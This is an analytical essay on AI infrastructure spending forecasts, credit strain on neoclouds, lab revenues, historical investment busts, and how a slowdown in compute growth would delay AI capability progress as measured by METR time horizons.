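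The dollar figures differ largely because they cover different companies and types of spending. TrendForce adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the five American hyperscalers and counts all their capex, including spending unrelated to AI. JPMorgan's November figure covers AI spending by the whole industry but excludes non-AI projects such as warehouses. S&P's September outlook includes SpaceX among its six companies, while Moody's includes CoreWeave instead.

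JPMorgan's forecast for 2028 refers to growth from one quarter to the next, which can differ from growth in the annual total. If spending rises steadily through 2026 and 2027, the last quarter of 2027 will be about 25 percent above that year's quarterly average. If spending then stayed flat through 2028, the total for the year would still be about 25 percent above 2027's. JPMorgan's five-year total suggests less growth than that, since $7 trillion over five years averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as in 2027.

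S&P's forecast also implies a slowdown. S&P expects its six companies to invest over $8 trillion from 2025 through 2030. If they spend about $1.3 trillion in 2025 and 2026 combined and $1.4 trillion in 2027, about $5.3 trillion remains for 2028 through 2030. Spending would then grow 12 percent a year after 2027, the same rate Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2028.

If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, the 2027 spending forecasts from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and TrendForce are all high enough for new compute to double that year. Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast is just short of that, and Entext's would raise new compute 1.75 times. None of the 2028 forecasts comes close to a doubling. Spending growth of 12 percent would raise new compute about 1.6 times, flat spending 1.4 times, and a 10 percent fall in spending 1.3 times.

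Because of higher prices, spending in 2027 could add less computing power than its growth suggests. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from $479 billion to almost $920 billion, but shipments to rise by only 36 percent (EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). The average server would therefore cost about 41 percent more. More powerful machines explain part of the increase, but TrendForce also attributes it to shortages, especially of memory. It raised its forecast for growth in cloud providers' capital spending in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent, partly because equipment prices had risen.

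Spending a larger share of the total on chips could help in 2028. But for new compute to double while total spending grows only 12 percent, that share would have to rise by about 28 percent, for example from 60 to 77 percent, which is a large shift for one year.

Forecasts of this boom have also been badly wrong, usually because they were too low. At the start of 2026, analysts expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend about $480 billion that year, according to the bond investor PIMCO. The consensus then climbed to nearly $690 billion, and by August, Bloomberg's figure for the hyperscalers was $791 billion. If the forecasts for 2028 are too low by as much, new compute could double again that year. But some of the forecasters who expect a slowdown in 2028 also expect very fast growth in 2027, so general pessimism about AI doesn't explain why they expect a slowdown.

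### Where credit is getting tight

Lenders treat the strongest and weakest borrowers very differently. S&P expects investor demand to be sufficient to finance AI infrastructure in 2027, but thinks weaker borrowers could pay more to borrow and lose access to the market sooner. Moody's expects most hyperscalers to cope with additional debt. It worries more about the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centers, and about small cloud companies and AI developers that depend on outside money. Moody's analysts wrote that if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at companies with less financial flexibility.

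Oracle is the weakest of the five. After S&P lowered its credit rating in 2026, investors demanded almost as much extra interest on its bonds as on junk bonds, the riskiest class. JPMorgan still recommended Oracle's bonds and expected four new financing deals for data centers that Oracle is building with OpenAI.

New AI borrowing worldwide fell about 80 percent, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). A data center executive told the Financial Times that financing a data center had become much harder. Monthly figures vary widely because a few very large deals can dominate a month, and companies may have brought some of their borrowing forward to June, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

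The clearest downgrade came in December, when Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for neocloud capital spending from 2027 through 2030 to $754.8 billion. SunMedia and CFi's *AI Neoclouds' Data-Center Spending to Fall 40 Percent* (2026) both give the earlier forecast as $1.27 trillion, which would make the cut about 40 percent. According to CFi's report on neocloud stocks, the new total also covers data-center developers, so it is unclear exactly which companies the forecast includes. Bloomberg's analysts blame delays, permits, high government bond yields and weaker credit markets. One of them, Mandeep Singh, said almost all the conditions that favored rapid expansion until mid-2026 had since worsened.

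The cut removes about $130 billion a year from the forecast. That is a disaster for some neoclouds but only about 9 percent of the $1.4 trillion JPMorgan expects the industry to spend in 2027. The hyperscalers matter far more to total spending, and Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecasts by 11 percent for Microsoft and just 2 percent for Amazon. Hyperscalers will probably buy some of the chips that neoclouds can no longer afford.

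The buildout may also be raising its own borrowing costs. Government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several rich countries. The Bank of England mainly blames energy prices, inflation and government debt, but adds that AI investment increases the demand for capital and may be pushing up interest rates around the world.

Much of the money companies raise in 2027 will pay for data centers in 2028, so a credit squeeze in 2027 would have little effect on compute until 2028.

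### Sold-out capacity

Customers are renting all the compute they can get. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2026 that the company was "largely sold out through 2027" (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Oracle had 97.9 percent of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20 percent higher. Its contracted future revenue reached $664 billion.

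Prices for CoreWeave's older chips, from Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, rose 30 to 50 percent in a single quarter. This helps lenders, because many loans depend on what a chip will earn in its fourth or fifth year. It also weakens a common argument against the buildout, that each new generation of chips makes the previous one worthless. But the high prices may not outlast the shortage. If chip supply doubles in 2027, owners of older chips will face much more competition.

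Full data centers don't guarantee a profit either. CoreWeave lost $1.27 a share in a quarter when its revenue rose 168 percent to $3.66 billion. Contracted revenue also depends on customers paying what they owe. Many of those customers are AI companies that rely on investors themselves, so part of the cloud companies' order books depends on investor confidence, as their borrowing does.

### The revenue that $1 trillion a year requires

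Suppose companies spend $1 trillion in one year, $700 billion on computing hardware and $300 billion on buildings and power equipment. This is close to the split in Dean's forecast for 2025. Suppose also that the hardware lasts five years and the buildings 20, and that investors want a return of 10 percent a year. The yearly payment that recovers a cost C over n years at a rate of return r is:

**payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

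This gives $185 billion a year for the hardware and $35 billion for the buildings. At the IEA's capital costs, $1 trillion buys about 22 GW, and running that at full load all year costs about $39 billion at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. The owners therefore need about $260 billion a year from this one year's investment, before staff, maintenance and taxes. The table shows how the result changes with chip life and the return.

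| Life of the hardware | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $320 billion | $355 billion | $395 billion |
| 5 years | $225 billion | $260 billion | $295 billion |
| 6 years | $200 billion | $235 billion | $270 billion |

Higher borrowing costs barely change the economics of the buildout. An extra percentage point of return adds about $7 billion a year, or less than 3 percent, to what the owners need, and hyperscalers' bonds have lost only 0.23 points. Expensive credit hurts the buildout mainly when lenders refuse to lend at all. Chip lifespan matters more, because the owners need almost $100 billion more if chips last three years instead of five.

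The requirement grows with each year of investment. After three years of investing $1 trillion a year, the owners need about $780 billion a year, and after five years about $1.3 trillion. From then on, new hardware mostly replaces old hardware, so the requirement rises slowly as buildings accumulate.

A hyperscaler can accept less than this for a while. Its advertising, shopping or software business pays most of its bills, and some of the new chips improve those businesses without bringing in separate AI revenue. It might also accept a poor return because it fears losing customers to a rival. Neoclouds have no such business to fall back on, so they are much closer to needing this much to survive.

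### What Anthropic and OpenAI can pay

The leading labs are among the largest customers for this compute. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, about a quarter of what the owners need from one $1 trillion investment.

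Anthropic can't spend all its revenue on compute, however. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in that quarter, or about 59 percent of revenue. It still had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge. If compute takes 59 percent of revenue, a lab needs about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar of compute. If labs were the only customers, they would need roughly $440 billion of revenue a year to support a single $1 trillion investment.

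Anthropic also has about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Paid evenly over ten years, these would cost about $90 billion a year, more than its current revenue. Another quarter of growth at the latest rate, 47 percent, would bring revenue above that level. The roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public in November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*) would pay for about two years of compute at the current rate.

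OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that he expected the company's annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of that year. Revenue in 2026 would have to average two and a half times that rate to cover OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment alone. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating, so investors probably still pay for part of the compute.

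At current rates, the two labs together spend about $90 billion a year on compute. By the calculation above, that can support about $350 billion of chips and buildings, less than half of what the hyperscalers will spend in 2026. Other cloud customers and the hyperscalers' own services have to support the rest.

The labs' revenue growth has begun to slow. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for world spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, partly because the leading labs were adding new revenue more slowly (EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026). The firm also cited tighter financing and delays to 5.8 GW of American data centers.

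Companies will be settling their 2028 budgets at the end of 2027, and Anthropic's revenue by then depends heavily on its quarterly growth rate. If it kept growing 47 percent a quarter, its annualized revenue would reach about $470 billion, and lenders would have little reason to hold back. At 20 percent a quarter, which more than doubles revenue every year, it would be about $170 billion, and at 10 percent about $110 billion. The forecasts of flat spending in 2028 fit the two slower paths much better than the fastest one.

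## What would a crash in AI investment do to the supply of compute?

If spending levels off in 2028, compute will grow more slowly. A crash would slow it further, because companies would cancel planned chip purchases. People who expect a crash usually call the AI boom a bubble, meaning a period when prices or spending depend on returns that do not arrive.

By this definition, a technology can be overbuilt and still transform the economy, because its users can benefit even if its investors lose money. Nobody can confirm a bubble until the returns are due, and a fall in share prices doesn't prove there was one. British railway shares collapsed in 1837, but railway investment rose from £3.3 million in 1836 to £11 million in 1839. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that the new lines did so well that the collapse looked premature within a few years. Their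 success encouraged a much larger boom in the 1840s, which ended badly.

### Railways and fiber

The table gives Odlyzko's figures for British railways.

| | 1845 | 1847 | 1850 | 1852 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the year | £13.1 million | £43.9 million | £13.1 million | £9.7 million | £10.9 million |
| Track in service (miles) | 2,441 | 3,945 | 6,621 | 7,336 | 10,433 |
| Revenue | £6.1 million | £8.4 million | £12.7 million | £15.0 million | £26.4 million |
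| Revenue per mile | £2,499 | £2,129 | £1,918 | £2,045 | £2,530 |

British railway investment peaked in 1847 at 7.3 percent of the country's economic output. It fell 78 percent over the next five years, and in 1860 it was still only a quarter of its peak. By comparison, AI capex of $1 trillion would be about 3 percent of US output, even if companies spent all of it in the US.

Share prices peaked much earlier, in the summer of 1845, and had fallen 64 percent by the end of 1849, but investment more than tripled between 1845 and 1847. Parliament authorized a record 4,538 miles of new lines in 1846, and companies that had already spent heavily on a line preferred a small return to none. In 1850 Parliament authorized just 8 miles, but companies still invested as much as in 1845.

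Many investors in Britain's 1840s railway boom lost most of their money, but the track remained and total revenue rose throughout the bust. Revenue per mile fell by about a quarter by 1848 and didn't recover until 1856. In 1855 the *Economist* called railways "an honour to our age and country" as engineering, but "great failures" commercially. Odlyzko writes that it is easy to argue that the boom benefited the British economy as a whole. The next boom to add about as much track came in the 1860s (Odlyzko 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*).

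The American telecom boom followed a 1996 law that opened the industry to more competition. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fiber networks cost around $100 billion. Capital spending by all US carriers peaked at roughly $120 billion in 2000 and fell by about half by 2003.

In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that prices had collapsed. A ten-year contract for one type of line had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. Carriers objected that the 95 percent idle figure included "dark" fiber, which had never carried data, and said that demand was still climbing. But demand was tiny compared with the new capacity. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate by Odlyzko that the US internet backbone carried about 300 gigabits a second in late 2002, less than half of what a single fiber could carry.

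Much of that fiber was probably never used. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2023) blames the arrival of better fiber, which companies sometimes ran through empty conduits left over from the boom. Odlyzko formed this impression from conversations and asked the list for firmer data. Communications of the ACM also describes companies laying new fiber while miles of the old cable remain unused.

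### Chips wear out faster than track

Data-center buildings and grid connections resemble those conduits because later generations of chips can use them. But computing hardware makes up most of the cost of an AI data center and lasts only a few years. Unlike a railway company that stopped investing in 1847 and still had its track ten years later, a cloud company that stops buying chips in 2027 will have few working chips left by 2033.

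The table shows what would happen to the stock of compute if spending on chips fell the way railway investment did after 1847. It assumes that sales of compute grow 2.5-fold a year until the peak and that each chip lasts five years. The stock at the peak is set at 100.

| Years after the peak | Spending falls like railway investment, price-performance improves 1.4 times a year | Same fall, no improvement in price-performance | Sales stop completely |
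|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 162 | 144 | 98 |
| 2 | 226 | 175 | 95 |
| 3 | 266 | 183 | 85 |
| 4 | 294 | 172 | 61 |
| 5 | 305 | 125 | 0 |

If chips keep improving, even a 78 percent fall in spending would leave yearly sales of compute close to their peak, and the installed stock would triple in five years. But sales would grow only 6 percent in the first year, far short of the doubling that continued scaling requires. If chips stop improving, the stock would grow for three years and then shrink as chips from the boom are retired. Even a complete halt in sales would shrink the stock by only 15 percent in three years, because most chips would be new after such fast growth, though a five-year halt would destroy it.

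Chips might stay in use longer in a bust. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, so they would have less reason to retire them if few new chips arrived. Old chips can also stay profitable for years. The television host Jim Cramer, quoted by Thoelcke, said CoreWeave's chief executive expects Nvidia chips he bought four years ago to earn more in 2027 than in any previous year. But that forecast depends on a shortage, which a crash would probably end.

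### How a crash would reach the chips

Share prices would probably fall first, but this wouldn't directly affect the supply of chips. A hyperscaler that pays mostly from its own cash can keep buying. Neoclouds are more exposed because they sell shares to raise money, and a low share price makes lenders nervous.

**Borrowing** then becomes more expensive or impossible, and refused loans do more damage than higher interest.

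**Orders** would fall next. Companies would first cancel data centers they hadn't started building, and would probably finish many of the others, as the railway companies did. Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers would also delay the fall in production. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. The goods Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion, so if the commitments are all for parts and manufacturing, they cover more than three years of production at the current rate. If customers cancelled, Nvidia would have a strong reason to sell the chips cheaply.

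**Chip prices** could fall a long way. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so it could halve its prices and still charge about twice what the chips cost to make. Half the spending on Nvidia's chips would then buy the same amount of compute. Nvidia could make a cut this large only once, though, and it would then have less money to develop better chips.

**Existing capacity** would change hands, but nearly all of it could keep running even if the crash ruined many investors. When a neocloud goes bankrupt, its lenders can sell its chips or rent them out. Whatever an owner paid for a chip, running it is worthwhile as long as the rent covers the running costs. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion investment, owners needed $260 billion a year, of which $39 billion was for electricity. Allowing something for staff and maintenance as well, rents could fall by roughly 80 percent before owners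 had a reason to switch chips off.

### The autumn 2026 sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On October 30, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about spending (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). In the week to November 20, the S&P 500 fell 8.6 percent and the Nasdaq 10 percent, according to BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026). On November 20 alone, Nvidia fell 14.1 percent and the PHLX index of chip stocks fell about 10.7 percent. Huxiu's *US Stocks Collapse, Nvidia Plunges More Than 14 Percent* (2026), a Chinese report, attributes the falls to doubts about returns on data centers, expected interest-rate rises and news that US regulators were examining possible accounting problems at Nvidia.

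Some of the swings had little to do with demand for chips. In late November, chip stocks rose sharply after a chief executive was reinstated, then lost most of the gain the next day (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*). On December 4 the Nasdaq fell another 2.4 percent after a report that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late (The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026).

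Chip sales meanwhile kept growing. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, up 110 percent from a year earlier. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signaled at the end of October that they would keep spending on data centers and chips. After the fall on November 20, the investment firm Wedbush still expected the big technology companies to spend about $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Huxiu.

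These figures can't rule out a later fall in deliveries. Nvidia's quarter ended before the worst of the sell-off, and railway investment kept rising for two years after railway shares peaked. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, which is a week longer than usual. Per week, that is 4 percent more than in the previous quarter, when revenue grew 20 percent. Companies tend to forecast cautiously, so the slowdown may not happen. The hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027, due early in the new year, will be better evidence.

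The weaker companies have already had to adjust. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November and that the company had expected nearly 20 percent more. OpenAI also reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, fell 12 percent on December 4, while OpenAI's rival Anthropic rose 4 percent. Deutscher suggests that Anthropic may have risen because investors thought OpenAI's smaller funding round would help it.

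### Who would get the compute

A leading lab's compute can grow quickly even when the world's total grows slowly. Suppose the world's stock of compute grows 10 percent, from 100 units to 110, while one lab's share rises from 10 to 20 percent. The lab's compute goes from 10 units to 22, an increase of 120 percent, while everyone else's compute falls from 90 units to 88. Even if the world's stock shrank by a fifth, to 80 units, a 20 percent share would give the lab 16 units, 60 percent more than before.

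A crash would make it easier for a stronger lab to increase its share of compute, because weaker labs would give up capacity and the price of renting chips would fall. But the lab couldn't keep doubling its share, because other companies also need chips to serve their customers.

A lab with a profitable parent is best placed to gain from a crash. If Google's cloud customers cut back, Google could give the chips they had been renting to Google DeepMind without raising any money. Google's parent, Alphabet, would probably have to buy fewer new chips in a crash because its free cash flow is already negative, but it would keep the ones it has.

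A lab that depends on outside money could lose compute just as it became cheap. Suppose a lab pays $50 billion a year in rent, $35 billion of it from customers and $15 billion from investors. If the investors withdraw and rents stay the same, it can afford only 70 percent of its compute. If rents halve, the $35 billion pays for 40 percent more compute than before. But a lab locked into long contracts at the old price benefits from lower rents only if its providers agree to renegotiate. They might, since few other customers would pay the old price.

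OpenAI is closer to this example than to Google. Its annualized revenue roughly equals its compute commitment for 2026, which leaves nothing for staff or other costs. Anthropic has no parent either, but the money from its stock-market listing would let it keep renting compute for some time after investors lost interest. It could also rent more from rivals such as SpaceXAI.

### A short bust or a long one

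Wedbush described the November 20 fall as mostly panic selling, and Huxiu argues that investors were repricing AI shares while demand for compute kept growing. BigGo Finance adds that the S&P 500 has usually rebounded strongly after weekly falls of 5 percent or more. Those rebounds are weak evidence about chips, though, because share prices can recover without new chip orders.

There are better reasons to expect a short bust. Some buyers would still have plenty of cash. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in cash in its latest fiscal year, and it was the only one of the five big spenders in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article whose cash flow still covered its capex in the third quarter. Cheaper chips would let such companies buy more for the same money. A glut of chips would also clear much faster than the glut of fiber did, because chips wear out within a few years and their owners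 must then replace them or leave the business.

Governments might help too. In November, South Korea prepared a fund to stabilize its stock market. Such a fund supports share prices and doesn't pay for data centers, but it could calm lenders. In early December, however, investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates at its next meeting, which would make borrowing more expensive. A weak jobs report had reduced bets on further increases in 2027.

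Others expect lasting damage. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that a downturn at the technology giants could spread through the whole economy. That would reduce the advertising and software sales that pay for much of the buildout. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower suggested in November that spending on data centers through 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion previously projected. Spending would then be lower for a long period, even without a sudden crash. Nesov's projection is gloomier still, with spending on the largest training systems growing only about 10 percent a year for decades after 2028.

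A crash could limit the supply of chips even after demand recovers. Suppliers that lose money on new capacity usually wait before they build more, and an advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. TSMC was slow to expand even during the boom. If TSMC and ASML cut their expansion plans in 2027, new chips could still be scarce in the early 2030s.

How long a bust lasted would depend most on which companies stopped buying. If the neoclouds failed, the hyperscalers could take over most of their chips and many of their orders, and deliveries might dip for only a few quarters. If the hyperscalers cut back sharply, no other group of buyers would be large enough to replace them, since the five largest hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute.

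## If compute growth slows, how much does AI progress slow?

A crash or a chip shortage would affect a takeoff only by slowing AI progress, which depends on algorithms as well as chips. If labs find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, slower compute growth would slow progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. It would matter much less if labs find better algorithms mainly by employing more or better researchers.

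In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues built a forecasting model on the first assumption. Its main result is that halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of time horizons.

### The model step by step

The first equation connects compute and algorithms to capability:

**Y = F(A × C)**

Y is the 50 percent time horizon in minutes. C is the compute used to train a model, in FLOP, and A is a multiplier for algorithm quality. Doubling A helps as much as doubling C, so forecasters call A × C effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

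The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The left side is how fast A rises, and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much it helps to run more experiments. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use compute as the only input because they assume that chips rather than people limit progress.

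The rest takes three steps. Growth rates here are logarithms, so half of "four times a year" is "twice a year".

1. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the point where the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. A then grows λ/β times as fast as E.
2. Growth in Y equals ε × (growth in C + growth in A). Here ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1 percent.
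3. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, C and E grow at the same rate. Combining this with the first two steps gives:

**growth in time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute**

Proportionality holds only if ε stays constant, that is, if F is a power law. Whitfill and colleagues infer a constant ε from history. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate, so the ratio of the two rates was roughly constant too.

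They estimate ε at 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95. If research compute grows 3.4 times a year, those values imply that the time horizon doubles every 7.7 months, close to the historical seven months. If compute growth halves, to about 1.8 times a year, the doubling time rises to about 15 months.

Two steady trends over the same years can't show by themselves that one caused the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6 times a year. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation and let their number keep growing, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They don't add AI researchers, and their model assumes that a software-only intelligence explosion can't happen, so its forecasts aren't evidence against one.

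### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models with the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes and roughly meet that condition. The team ran METR's tasks directly on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated time horizons for the other data points from benchmark scores.

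The team fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). Time horizons leveled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied within the family. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. With ε estimated at 0.454, ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms don't change.

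The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they come from only two families, and the team doesn't consider them decisive. They also test only the first equation. Skeptics mostly dispute the second, in which experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, and comparing models that use the same algorithms can't test that.

A curve that flattens as compute rises fits the data slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. With flattening, a compute slowdown would delay progress more, because each further gain would need more compute. In the team's forecast, flattening increases the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

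A shortage of training text is a separate reason to expect some flattening. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated that a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 could use 1,400 trillion tokens (pieces of words) if the lab chose a common type of design that needs a lot of data. The largest datasets developers had disclosed by the spring of 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion. Labs can repeat a text about five times with little loss and up to about 15 times with some benefit, but that still leaves a large gap.

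### How long a slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast has AI completing one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown starts.

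AI has since improved much faster than either forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest figures, which show public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months since then would have raised it to only about seven hours, although the change of tasks makes this comparison rough.

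A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a month in about 9 months. If the rate of horizon growth halved immediately, it would take about 19 months. The table also covers a year of work (2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings) and a slowdown that begins in 2028.

| Time horizon | Current pace continues | Growth halves now | Growth halves at the start of 2028 |
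|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | September 2027 | June 2028 | September 2027 |
| One year of work | October 2028 | August 2030 | Mid-2029 |

A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect the one-month milestone but would delay the one-year milestone by about nine months. If a steeper slowdown cut a lab's compute growth from 3.4 times a year to the 1.4 times that better chips alone provide, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 13 months.

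The doubling time in this example is more certain than the starting horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the normal spread between people, would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size in the 27-hour starting horizon would put the one-month milestone between 5 and 14 months away.

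AI's performance on real work may also lag far behind such extrapolations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at the current pace. The lag would be longer if internal horizons grow more slowly than the extrapolated ones, as Naam found OpenAI's did between June and October.

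### Did compute cause the acceleration of 2026?

The growth rate of time horizons has almost doubled, so the model implies that the growth rate of research compute should have too. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute historically grew at nearly the same rate. Time horizons now double every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, so OpenAI's research compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year.

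Total compute hasn't grown nearly that fast. Worldwide sales are still growing about 2.5-fold a year, and OpenAI's compute was on course to quadruple in 2026. For its research compute to grow tenfold while the total quadrupled, the share going to research would have to grow 2.5-fold in a year. By Dean's estimates, that share was 44 percent at a leading lab in 2024, and 2.5 times that would be 110 percent, which is impossible. Labs don't publish the split for 2026, but faster growth in research compute can explain only part of the acceleration.

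The gap is smaller if compute is measured by its capacity for reinforcement learning, which labs now use heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating the attempts is much like running AI agents, and Epoch AI estimates one year's growth in capacity at 4.6-fold for agents but only 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. If OpenAI's chips improved in the same proportion, its capacity for this kind of work would have grown about sevenfold in 2026, which is still less than tenfold but much closer.

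Labs may also have found a better use for the compute they had. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The acceleration came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically.

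*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's first update of 2026, argued that if a shift of compute into reinforcement learning caused the acceleration in time horizons, the acceleration should fade once there is little compute left to shift. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and the post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, horizons were still growing tenfold a year.

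Pretraining sped up as well, which reinforcement learning can't explain. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the words that actually come next. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

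*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the new rate means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises about 17 percent a year, up from 2 percent. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute.

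The sevenfold figure partly reflects how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Since GPT-3.5, the two lines together average a fall of roughly 0.05 a year, so the pace in 2026 was about three times the average. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

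In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of research all at once. It could then train several larger models in quick succession on the compute it had accumulated. This explanation fits the known training runs, which hardly grew in 2025 while OpenAI's compute tripled. If gw is right, compute still caused the improvement, but after a long delay, and progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

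Broader measures of capability also showed no break in early 2026. Researchers at METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which could explain why the ECI and METR's own index stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) is a Swedish report on their note.

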